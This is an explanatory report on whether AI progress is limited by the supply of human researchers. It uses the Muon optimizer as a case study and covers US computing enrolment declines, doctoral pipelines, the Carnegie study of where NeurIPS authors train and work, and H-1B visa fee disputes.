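# Does AI research still depend on a limited supply of human researchers?

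## What goes into AI research, and what would a shortage of people look like?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of making AI systems more capable or cheaper to build, including the engineering this requires. Most of it now concerns large models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer works through enormous quantities of text, images or practice tasks and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce errors. Companies that train models at or near the best available level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs.

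A small group of highly trained people has driven much of the progress in AI, and many of them moved to another country to study or work. Progress has also relied on fast-growing amounts of computing power, and AI systems now do part of the research. How much the supply of people still limits the pace of progress depends on what researchers do, and the history of a single invention illustrates most of that work.

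### One idea, from proposal to use

Muon is an optimizer, a rule for updating a model's parameters based on its errors on a batch of data. AdamW, the long-standing standard, sizes each parameter's adjustment separately. Muon evens out the adjustment across a whole table of parameters so that a few strong directions of change do not dominate the rest.

AdamW worked, but someone first had to think it was worth trying, and the same weeks could have gone into better data or a different model design. Research taste is judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, and researchers disagree about how much more of it would help. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One thought that a few experiments are probably worth far more than all the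 others, so choosing better could help a lot. Another thought that many people already choose well, and that noisy results limit how good anyone can get at it.

The next step was writing the code, which in small experiments tends to cost more than running it, according to Forethought's interviewees. Most bugs also surface at that stage, before anyone pays for a large run. Muon was developed through small experiments like these. As the blogger varunneal recounts, it came out of the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Competitors have since cut the record from 45 minutes to about 2.2, partly by refining Muon. Testing a wrong guess there costs very little. Keller Jordan, Muon's lead author, says "I only trust speedruns" and puts little faith in published comparisons of optimizers.

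A speedrun cannot show whether the idea works on a model thousands of times larger, and gains often shrink as models grow. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, describes one way to test this, a "scaling ladder". Researchers train a series of ever larger models with the proposed change, give each the same amount of text per active parameter (the parameters used to process any one word), and compare the results with those of an unchanged series. The models in the company's ladder range from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. Changes that still help at larger sizes become part of the next baseline, and the process starts again. People also have to keep the runs going. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to list everything a frontier lab's researchers do, has over sixty tasks in six categories.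 A good part of one category consists of watching runs, catching faults and getting large clusters of chips working again.

Whether a design change looks like an improvement can depend on how training is measured. Microsoft AI uses an "efficiency gain", which is the ratio of the training resources the old design needs to those the new one needs to reach the same quality. A figure above one favours the change. One layout the company tested scored 0.94, or nearly even, when engineers counted arithmetic operations. It scored 0.73 when they measured time on the actual chips, meaning that the existing design could reach the same quality in about three quarters of the time.

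Unfair comparisons can also mislead researchers. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a proposed refinement of the Muon optimizer in 81 small training runs. It finds that most of the refinement's advantage disappears once the standard version's settings are chosen with equal care, though the small advantage that remains grows with model size. The runs all fit on one modest chip, but the test also needed someone to suspect that the original comparison was unfair.

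The last and most expensive decision is what to scale up. Microsoft trained the base model behind MAI-Thinking-1 on about 8,000 advanced chips and 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Few companies would pay for a second run of that size just to test another optimizer, so they have to extrapolate, and extrapolations of Muon's value have not all agreed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted curves to smaller runs and projected that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. By then the developers of the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 had adopted Muon for far larger models, and Microsoft later used it for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Their adoption of Muon does not prove the projection wrong, but it does show that someone at each company had to weigh incomplete evidence and commit a great deal of computing power to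 the choice.

### What people, computing power and data contribute

Muon's benefit is an example of algorithmic progress, an improvement in method that reaches the same capability with less training compute (the computing power that goes into training a model for use). In the tests reported in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), Muon needed about 35% less computing than AdamW for the same result, a saving of a factor of 1.55. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of a factor of two. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Because such savings multiply, about fifteen gains of a factor of 1.55 would produce a reduction that large.

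People supply the questions, the judgement and a shrinking part of the code. Experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, supplies the evidence. Labs use most of their research compute for experiments and other preparatory work, such as generating artificial training data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the training runs behind released models took about 10% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and about 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. Training compute is then used to train the final model with the chosen methods. A lab can also make a model more capable by training it with more compute and no new ideas, so better models are not in themselves evidence of better research.

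Data also limits research. A language model needs text, and a model that learns by practice needs tasks whose answers can be scored. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed to robotics, where researchers must collect data from the physical world, a process that more thinking does little to speed up.

AI systems complicate the division between labour and computing power because they can do research work, such as writing code or proposing experiments, but run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count the computing power that runs these systems as a separate input. A lab short of people may be able to make up for it by buying more chips, provided the systems can do the work.

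In the first three quarters of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $48 million on all its staff, according to figures that Epoch AI compiled from the company's stock-market filings. The higher spending on computing doesn't show that it limits research more than staff does, because that depends on whether more of one input can make up for too little of another.

A baker who runs short of butter can use margarine and still make the cakes. Bakers and ovens, however, need each other. In a bakery with one oven, a tenth baker would mostly wait to use it, and a baker working alone has no use for a tenth oven. An input is a bottleneck when a shortage of it holds back output, however much the owner adds of everything else. Most real cases fall between these two extremes. A clever baker can plan the day so that the oven never stands empty, and a clever researcher can design an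 experiment that answers the same question with a tenth of the computing, but both eventually run out of such tricks. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is near zero for bakers and ovens and well above one for butter and margarine.

If researchers and experiment compute can easily substitute for each other in AI research, a lab can make up for having few researchers with plenty of chips, or for having few chips with brilliant researchers. If research requires both, hiring people without buying chips soon stops helping, as does buying chips without hiring people.

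### Three groups of people

"AI talent" can mean at least three populations of very different sizes.

Computing students are the broadest pool. Most will never train a large model, and many will write ordinary business software or leave the field. Counting them helps somewhat in estimating the supply of AI researchers ten years from now, but very little in estimating today's.

The AI workforce is harder to count because the total depends so heavily on the definition. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States had jobs building AI systems in March 2026. CSET's older method, which counted everyone in a list of relevant occupations, gives nearly 28 million. For the new figure, the researchers used a classifier to find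 the share of each occupation's job advertisements that involve building AI, then assumed that the same share of current employees do such work. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI jobs. Even the narrower count includes data scientists, data engineers and some project managers, and a typical worker in it is more likely to be building AI into a company's products than designing the next frontier model.

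Far fewer people, probably a few thousand worldwide, set the direction of frontier models. They choose which experiments to run, judge whether an improvement will hold at larger scale and decide what goes into the final training run. No statistical office has a category for them, and any count depends on how one distinguishes setting the direction from carrying it out.

One of these groups can have a surplus while another has a shortage, because their members are poor replacements for one another. A new graduate who cannot find a programming job cannot fill a lab's need for someone who has led a very large training run. Only a small number of companies offer that experience, and they have few places for beginners. Conversely, hospitals and banks can struggle to hire data engineers while new PhDs compete for a handful of research posts at frontier labs. In *Defining the AI Workforce* (2026),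 CSET warns that using a single label for people who build AI, people who use it and people whose jobs it may change makes technical shortages difficult to diagnose.

### The stock of researchers and the flow into it

This year's research depends on the stock of researchers, which is everyone able to do the work today. The flow is the number who join each year minus the number who retire or move to something else. Debates about education are mostly about the flow.

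When more people join a field each year, its total number of researchers changes slowly. Suppose a field has 3,000 leading researchers, and each year 300 people join and 100 leave. The total grows by 200 a year, or about 7%. If a government doubles the number who join, the total grows by 500 a year and still takes six years to double. The extra recruits also take years to train. A first degree takes three or four years, a doctorate often five or more, and learning to run large experiments takes some time after that. A school-leaver who chooses computing because of this year's salaries may become a leading researcher in about a decade, by which time the salaries may have fallen and the work may have changed. Having more researchers may not speed up progress either, if discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out.

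There are quicker ways to add researchers. Physicists and mathematicians can retrain in a year or two, and some excellent researchers never took a doctorate. Immigration can increase the number in one country, but only by reducing it in another. A lab can grow faster still by hiring from its rivals. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, but that figure includes salespeople and lawyers, and a researcher who moves between labs adds nothing to the world's supply. The leading companies could therefore hire rapidly even if the supply of leading researchers were nearly fixed.

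### Signs of a shortage

A shortage of people is holding back progress if a few more suitable researchers would noticeably speed up the work, even if the lab bought no more chips. Nobody can observe this directly, so outsiders have to rely on symptoms, each of which can have other causes.

Rising pay is the most visible sign of a shortage. If labs want more researchers than exist, they bid against each other and salaries climb. But pay also climbs when the same work becomes more valuable. A company with billions of dollars of chips may rationally pay a very high salary for slightly better judgement about how to use them, even when the next-best candidate is nearly as good. It may also pay to keep a researcher, or the secrets they know, away from a competitor. In all these cases, pay reflects the researcher's value to one company, and the field as a whole may gain much less.

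Unfilled posts seem a more direct sign of a shortage, but the data on them are poor. CSET notes that employers do not advertise every job and advertise some they do not intend to fill, and that an advertisement's text may come from a standard template or describe an ideal candidate who does not exist. The problem is worst at the top of the field, where a lab is likely to approach the person it wants without advertising. A post can also stay open because the lab would rather wait for an exceptional candidate, which reflects its standards as much as a scarcity of people.

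How busy a lab's research chips are is weak evidence of whether it is short of people. Chips can sit idle because researchers have too few good ideas to test, but Denain and Wu also mention gaps between runs, failed jobs and time spent debugging. Chips can also be busy despite a shortage of good ideas, since a lab can always fill them with mediocre experiments. A lab can also rent out capacity it doesn't need, so spare capacity at one lab may show up as activity at another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. A long queue of experiments, which one of Forethought's interviewees described, suggests that chips are the tighter limit, but only if the experiments in the queue are worth running.

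The closest thing to a natural experiment is to see whether a lab's models improve more slowly after several leading researchers leave. But people often leave because a project is already going badly, in which case progress would have slowed anyway. A model released three months after a resignation also mostly reflects work done before it, and the lab can still use the leavers' methods, which remain in its code and are known to their former colleagues. If the leavers join a competitor, the field as a whole may lose nothing. Even a clear slowdown would show only that those particular people were hard to replace at that moment, not how much faster the lab would have moved with twice as many of them.

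## Are fewer people studying computing and AI?

In the United States, the number of computing students has fallen since 2024 at every level, from two-year colleges to graduate school. The number of people finishing computing doctorates, the group closest to AI research, is still at a record high because most of them started around 2020. How much the fall in enrolment affects AI research will depend on which students stayed away and for how long.

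### Enrolment at each level

Enrolment in computer and information sciences in autumn 2026 was 12.4% lower than a year earlier at four-year colleges, 12.3% lower at two-year colleges and 10.4% lower among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). The category includes information technology and similar subjects as well as computer science.

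In autumn 2025, four-year computer science enrolment in the US fell by 8.1%, from about 659,700 students to 606,100, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. Graduate enrolment fell by 14.0%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026). The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) then recorded falls of 8.4% at four-year colleges and 11.2% at two-year colleges.

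The autumn 2026 figures come from a panel of colleges, and final estimates will replace them in January. If the early figures hold, computing has lost about a fifth of its four-year students and nearly a quarter of its graduate students in two years. Total college enrolment still rose by 0.2% in autumn 2026, and four-year enrolment in health subjects rose by 6.2%.

The decline follows a long boom. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) gives figures for the narrower group of students majoring in computer science itself at four-year colleges. Their number rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell 11% to 206,442 in 2025, which was still 39% higher than in 2018. Some colleges have seen sharper falls. At Carleton College in Minnesota, MarketWatch found 73 computer science majors in the final year and 34 in the year below.

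Among bachelor's students who started in autumn 2024, 85.0% of those in computer science returned to college a year later, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. This was the lowest rate among the ten largest fields. The rate in engineering was 93.1%.

### New doctorates and their first jobs

Figures from departments that train doctoral students are a better guide to the future supply of AI researchers than these totals. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers such departments in the United States and Canada. It compares 2025 with 2024 in two ways, which give conflicting results for undergraduates.

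| New students, 2024 to 2025 | Computer science, departments that reported every year since 2020 | All computing fields, departments that reported in both years |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | −12.9% | +1.2% |
| Master's | −10.3% | −15.0% |
| Doctoral | −15.0% | −12.8% |

Only 141 of the 226 departments that the Computing Research Association invited sent in data in 2025, and the respondents change from year to year, so a simple total would change with them. The association therefore bases its long-run trends on a constant group of departments (63 for doctoral study). The second comparison requires data from only two years, so it includes more departments (119 for doctoral entry). It also appears to include computer engineering and information science, because its 2,982 new doctoral students outnumber the 2,803 that all respondents reported in computer science.

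New enrollment in master's and doctoral programs fell on both measures. For undergraduates, one measure fell steeply and the other rose slightly, so the survey is largely inconclusive and the Clearinghouse's national count is the better evidence.

Meanwhile, the constant group awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, 16.1% more than in 2024 and 50.6% more than in 2020. Of all new US computing PhD graduates whose location their departments knew, 93% took a first job in the United States and 1.6% went to China.

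In the constant group, industry hired 61.4% of graduates whose employer was known, up from 54.8% in 2024 but slightly below the 63.1% of 2022, according to the Computing Research Association. These shares are less precise than they look because departments could not report the type of employer for more than a quarter of the year's graduates.

AI is the most common specialty among new computing PhD graduates. Inside Higher Ed reported that it accounted for 28% of them in 2022–23, and it was still the most common in 2025. The absolute numbers are small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same survey, counts 442 new AI PhD graduates who went into industry, universities or government in 2024. Of these, 288 went into industry, only eight more than in 2022, while the number going to universities rose from 79 to 145.

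The survey misses some departments, but even twice as many graduates would be a small number of new hires for industry as a whole. The fast-growing frontier labs must therefore have found most of their recruits elsewhere.

### When a fall in entry reaches the workforce

In the constant group, 1,446 students started computer science doctorates in 2025, about 255 fewer than in 2024. Around 10,000 students are enrolled in these programmes and roughly 1,600 start in a typical year, which implies that students stay about six years on average.

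Suppose four in five students finish, with a quarter of them taking five years, half taking six and a quarter taking seven. If the intake of new students had stayed at its 2024 level, these departments would award about 1,360 doctorates a year, close to the current record. The table shows how many fewer they would award if intake fell for one year and then recovered, or if it stayed 15% lower.

| Year | Doctorates lost, one-year fall | Doctorates lost, lasting fall |
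|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 0 | 0 |
| 2030 | 51 (4%) | 51 (4%) |
| 2031 | 102 (7.5%) | 153 (11%) |
| 2032 | 51 (4%) | 204 (15%) |
| 2033–2035 | 0 | 204 each year (15%) |
| Total by 2035 | 204 | 1,020 |

Output would start to fall in 2030, though a one-year dip would be hard to notice. The Computing Research Association also expects the drop to show up in the early 2030s.

The effect on the total number of researchers is smaller still. If these departments had produced an average of 1,000 doctorates a year for fifteen years, and all those people still worked in computing, the total would be 15,000. The doctorates lost to a one-year fall in entry would equal 1.4% of that total, and those lost to a lasting fall would equal 6.8% by 2035. The total could still grow, because after a lasting fall the departments would award about 1,157 doctorates a year, close to the 1,164 they awarded in 2024.

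Entry may have fallen again since then. In the Clearinghouse's preliminary figures for autumn 2026, doctoral enrolment in all subjects is down only 0.5%, but that total includes students who started years ago and does not list computing separately.

The fall in undergraduate numbers will take about a decade to affect the number of doctorates awarded, and doctoral programmes are unlikely to run short of applicants. The constant group received about 25 applications for every student who started in 2025, although one person may apply to many departments. A smaller undergraduate pool would matter if it lost some of the strongest students, but enrolment figures cannot show whether this has happened.

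### Why fewer students are choosing computing

The proposed causes are weak hiring of new developers, visa problems, cuts to research funding, fear of automation and a shift towards degrees in AI. Each would keep different students away, so these explanations can be tested, at least roughly.

#### Visas

Visa problems should reduce the number of foreign students but have little effect on the number of Americans. Master's programmes fit that pattern. The number of new full-time master's students in science, engineering and health combined fell 10.0% from 2024 to 2025, according to *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), from the US National Science Foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

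Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports that the number of students on temporary visas fell by 19,903, or 32.5%. Together the two figures imply that the number of new master's students who were US citizens or permanent residents rose by about 7%.

The number of new master's students on temporary visas had already fallen by 22% between 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration began restricting student visas in 2025, so that year's policy changes cannot be the whole explanation.

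At doctoral level, foreign students account for most of the fall. The number of new full-time doctoral students on temporary visas fell by 3,841, or 16.2%, while the total fell by 9.9%. In most of the past few years, about 27,000 citizens and permanent residents have started doctorates in these fields. If the 2024 figure was similar, it fell by 4% to 5% in 2025, and visa holders accounted for about three quarters of the total decline.

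A loss of foreign students probably hurts computing more than the average science. Temporary visa holders earned 61% of US computing doctorates in 2024, compared with 38% across science and engineering, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. Computing master's programmes are similarly vulnerable. Total computer science master's enrolment in the Taulbee Survey's constant group fell by 26.2% in 2025, from 35,735 to 26,367. The Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely reasons.

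#### Research funding

US universities usually pay doctoral students in the sciences, often from a supervisor's research grant, so the number of places depends on funding as well as demand. Demand for computing doctorates has been strong, but the number of new students fell in 2025. In the constant group, applications from abroad rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and domestic applications rose from 4,444 to 6,419.

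Most applicants for autumn 2025 would have applied the previous winter, so some foreign applicants may have later changed their minds or failed to get a visa. Visas cannot explain why fewer Americans started doctorates, but funding might. The Association of American Universities reports that doubts about federal grants have made many universities cautious about taking on new doctoral students, whom they may have to support for years. Departments also have fewer people to supervise doctoral students. The constant group lost 6.6% of its assistant professors and 5.4% of its full professors in 2025.

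This decline may have affected AI less than other fields. The American Institute of Physics describes an outside analysis of the National Science Foundation's 2025 graduate fellowships, which found that the awards heavily favoured AI, machine learning and quantum information. If other funders have the same preference, doctoral places in AI may have fallen by less than 15%, or not at all. The Taulbee Survey records students' specialties when they graduate, so it will not show whether this happened until about 2031.

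#### Jobs and automation

Poor job prospects are a more plausible reason for the undergraduate decline than visas or grants. Hiring of entry-level software developers has cooled as AI agents take over more of the work, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026). Visas don't explain much of the decline because 89% of those who earned bachelor's degrees in AI-related software subjects in 2024 were US residents, according to Stanford HAI. Grants don't explain much of it either, because undergraduates do not depend on research grants for their places.

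It is hard to tell whether students are reacting to jobs already lost or to those they expect AI to take. *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?* (Light, 2026) comes closest to testing the second idea. Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, assembled enrolments in 50 million course sections at 1,019 US colleges. In 2025–26, computer science's share of enrolment fell for the first time in twenty years. The Next Web reported that enrolment in computer science classes dropped by about 4.6% at the average college.

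Light also scored 52 fields by how far language models can help with the tasks in their course descriptions. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, enrolment fell slightly more in fields with higher scores, as would be expected if students were avoiding whatever AI can do. By 2025–26, a gap in scores about the size of the one between sociology and computer science was associated with an enrolment decline of roughly 1.5%. Computer science enrolment fell by three times that in a single year, which suggests that much of its decline has causes specific to computing.

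The study cannot identify those causes. Light notes that AI can push enrolment in both directions, since it may make a skill less valuable to learn and the coursework easier to complete, and the data show only the net result. His other possible causes are weak junior hiring, doubts about the degree's value, poorer preparation in mathematics, demographic changes linked to immigration, and the growth of data science. Several of these worsened at about the same time, and enrolment records do not include students' reasons.

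Computing's share of enrolment has also fallen before, for reasons unrelated to language models. After the dot-com bubble burst in the early 2000s, it dropped much more sharply than it has so far this time.

The records also count class enrollments, so a psychology student who takes one programming course adds as much to the total as a future researcher taking the same course.

#### Degrees and minors in AI

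Students may still be studying computing, but in degrees with other names. Computer science enrolment across the University of California system fell by 6% in 2025. San Diego was the only campus where it did not fall, and the only one to add a separate AI major, according to Loizos (2026), in *The great computer science exodus (and where students are going instead)*. One campus is weak evidence, and separate AI degrees are not yet common.

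The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* found that in 2025, 18 of 135 departments ran or shared a separate bachelor's degree in AI, 27 of 136 a master's, and 6 of 136 a doctorate. Another 25 departments were planning a bachelor's degree and 19 a master's.

The Taulbee totals leave out some of these students. Of the 58 departments that answered a question about bachelor's degrees in AI, 36 said they exclude those degrees from their survey figures. But far fewer than 58 departments offer such degrees, so many of those answers may not refer to any students.

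A switch to AI degrees cannot easily explain the national decline. The federal classification of subjects places AI within computer and information sciences, so a student who switches from computer science to a correctly classified AI degree still counts in the Clearinghouse's total. A switch to data science can reduce the total, because the classification treats data science as an interdisciplinary subject.

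Minors and single courses have grown much faster than separate degrees. Fortune (2026) reported that the University of Florida enrols 14,000 students a year in AI-related courses, and that 71% of its spring 2026 graduates had taken at least one. These courses will produce many people who can use AI in other professions, but few lead to a research career without much more study.

### Other countries

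Fewer new computing students in the United States does not necessarily mean fewer computing students worldwide. The best comparable figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which counts graduates in information and communication technologies using the same definition across countries. These figures end in 2023, before the American decline began.

In that year the United States produced more of these graduates than any other country in the data, at every level from two-year degrees to doctorates, according to Stanford HAI. Several other countries were growing faster, including Brazil and Turkey, which each increased their number of bachelor's graduates by 30% in a year. The United States grew fastest at master's level, by 55%, but the OECD counts people where they study, and many of those graduates had come from abroad.

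The data don't cover China or India. Both probably train very large numbers of computing graduates, but no dataset counts them by the same definition as graduates elsewhere, so nobody can say with confidence whether the world total is rising or falling. China made AI lessons compulsory in schools from 2025–26, but even the oldest of those pupils are most of a decade away from a doctorate.

The students who did not come to the United States in 2025 may have enrolled at home or in a third country instead. If so, the world has lost few future researchers, and the main change is where they train.

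## Where do leading AI researchers train, and where do they work?

More than half of the researchers who publish at the field's leading conference earned their first degree in China. More of them now work in China than in the United States, which had a wide lead in 2022. These figures come from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, the Carnegie Endowment's China centre, published in September 2026.

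### How Carnegie counted

Ma and Yang studied authors at NeurIPS, an annual machine-learning conference that rejects about three quarters of submissions. In 2025 it accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. They followed 10,280 of these authors from first degree to current employer, a figure from 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of Ma's Washington Post article. Authors enter their own career histories on OpenReview, the NeurIPS submission website. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that AI tools helped process the data and people checked the results.

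The study treats the country of a researcher's first degree as their origin, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio counts as American. Career histories list degrees but rarely nationality, so this is the best measure available for thousands of people. An earlier study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it "a rough proxy".

Kaiming He, for example, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. There, he and his colleagues wrote the paper on residual learning, a way of training very deep networks, that Nature ranks as this century's most cited research. He now has a tenured post at MIT, so the study would class him as a Chinese-origin researcher working in the United States. When he wrote the paper, the study would have counted him as working in China, although his employer was American.

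The study continues a series by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo (2019) first examined authors at the 2018 conference, and two editions of its Global AI Talent Tracker covered 2019 and 2022. According to the *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, staff chose 186 papers at random for the 2022 edition and looked up all 867 of their authors by hand, giving a margin of error of 7 percentage points. MacroPolo counted Hong Kong as part of China.

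The new sample is twelve times larger but may be less representative, because it appears to include only authors with complete career histories, and some groups may fill in their profiles more carefully than others. If people working in China were a fifth more likely than everyone else to have a complete history, the true shares of authors working in China and the United States would be about equal, at roughly 36% to 37% each.

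In a separate count that supports the broad trend, The Economist found that 51% of authors at the 2025 conference had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019. Nearly 70% of those with Chinese first degrees had stayed there, more than double the 2019 share, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Such figures depend heavily on method, and The Economist's figure for origin is six points below Carnegie's.

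### What changed between 2022 and 2025

The exact shares by workplace in this table come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, and the rest from Carnegie.

| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 57% | 69% |
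| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

If 57% of authors took their first degree in China and 69% of those work there, then about 39% of all authors both took their first degree and work in China. About 41% of all authors work there, so only one or two in every hundred moved to China after a first degree elsewhere.

The United States depends far more on researchers who took their first degree abroad. About 13% of all authors took theirs in the United States and 89% of those stayed, which is about 12% of the total. Since 34% of all authors work in the United States, roughly two thirds of its researchers took their first degree in another country.

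China's share of the workforce rose by 13 to 14 percentage points. About half of the rise came from more authors having Chinese first degrees, and the rest came from a larger share of them working in China. If that share had remained at 57%, the growth in Chinese graduates alone would have raised China's share of the workforce to about 32%.

Carnegie also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures reflect moves made over whole careers, not in a single year. They are close to the difference, within the sample, between the number of people who work in a country and the number who took their first degree there. For the United States, that difference is 21.2% of 10,280 people (34.2% minus 13%), or about 2,180, and rounding explains the small discrepancy.

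The number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States almost certainly grew between 2022 and 2025, so their falling share does not mean that researchers are leaving the country on balance. The conference accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. Assuming that all the 2022 papers had as many authors as those in MacroPolo's sample, NeurIPS had about 12,900 authors that year, about 6,000 of them in the United States. By 2025 the American total was about 8,800, and the number in China had roughly tripled, from 3,500 to 10,400. These estimates are rough, partly because some people write several papers.

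This growth also explains how Chinese graduates can make up a larger part of the American workforce even though a smaller fraction of Chinese-origin researchers now works abroad. The number abroad still rose from about 2,500 to 4,500. Chinese graduates' share of US-based authors has risen by 4 points since 2022, when it was 38% according to the business news site KrASIA, but that rise is within the 2022 sample's margin of error.

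The conference's growth also makes "elite" a looser term than it was. The acceptance rate has hardly changed, but the conference had about twice as many authors in 2025 as before.

### Europe, India, South Korea and Singapore

Europe keeps 60% of the researchers who take their first degree there, well below the American rate and now below China's. It has become slightly more attractive as a workplace since 2022, but ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford have dropped out of Carnegie's ranking of the top 30 institutions. India's share of authors fell by 2 points, and a smaller proportion of its researchers now works in the United States. No Indian institution made the ranking in either year.

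South Korea keeps 77% of its researchers, a higher share than any country except the United States. Its technical university, KAIST, rose from 15th to third, while the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th.

Peking University took first place from Google, with Tsinghua second. Small differences in such rankings mean little. KrASIA cites a ranking of the same conference by the data project AI World that puts Tsinghua first, Google second and Peking third. MacroPolo divides credit for each paper equally among its authors, and a different rule can change the order.

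### Where people take a doctorate, and who leaves afterwards

For many researchers, where they attend graduate school determines which country they work in. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that nearly half of those earning AI-relevant doctorates in the United States were not US citizens. It also found that China produces more AI-relevant graduates than the United States at both bachelor's and doctoral level, and that China's totals are growing faster. About three fifths of the Chinese graduates in The Economist's count continued their studies in China, so they never had to decide whether to return from an American university.

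Most people who earn a science or engineering doctorate in the United States are still in the country fifteen years later. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, matched doctorates awarded between 1980 and 2019 to the graduates' later publications and used the addresses on those papers to see who had moved abroad. About 10% of graduates had left after five years, 20% after ten and 25% after fifteen. Among those whose dissertations involved AI, between 20% and 30% had left after fifteen years.

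China has been the most common destination for emigrants since the mid-2000s. About half of recent emigrants went to Asia, and 40% of those who moved to East or South Asia went to China. These figures imply that only about 2% of all graduates were in China five years after their doctorate.

The United States still benefits from the research of graduates who train there and then move abroad. Shvadron and colleagues tracked which countries' patents cite these graduates' work. American patent owners account for about 70% of patent citations to work the graduates published before leaving and about 50% of citations to work they published afterwards. The new country's share rises from about 2% to 10%. This is a real loss for the United States, but American companies still use far more of the research than companies in the graduates' new countries do.

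These rates describe a calmer period, since the newest graduates in the study finished in 2019 and the fifteen-year figures come from much older ones. The researchers also tracked only people with at least five publications, so they would miss a graduate who joined a secretive AI company and stopped publishing.

Carnegie's 2025 study followed up on 100 Chinese-origin researchers from MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had been at American universities or companies in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still doing research at US institutions, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). KrASIA reported that ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere. Few left the US even though relations between the two countries worsened over those six years, so China's gain since 2022 probably owes more to researchers who never left China than to those who went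 back.

### Jobs, visas and recruitment

Chinese graduates have better reasons to stay in China than they did a few years ago. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma describes both a push and a pull. The pull is a "formidable" domestic industry that includes companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are also giving engineers shares to keep them.

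American entry rules keep some researchers away. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 suspended entry for certain graduate students and researchers from China, and Ma has called for its repeal. It was in force well before the 2022 count, but such a policy takes years to have its full effect. Someone who could not start an American doctorate in 2021 might have written a NeurIPS paper from Beijing in 2025.

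The H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers, affects people later, when an American company wants to hire them. There are 65,000 new visas a year and 20,000 more for people with advanced degrees. President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas in 2025, and its legal status has changed several times since:

- In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee, as reported in CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*.
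- In July, an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, according to Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*.
- In August, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a permanent fee of $103,265 in DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026). It could make the rule final by the end of the year.
- In September, the administration renewed the blocked $100,000 fee and added further limits on hiring, according to Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*.

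A federal judge in California has also struck down the policies that agencies used to carry out the original fee, ruling that the agencies had ignored the required procedure (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*). So as of late 2026, employers cannot be sure what hiring a researcher from abroad will cost.

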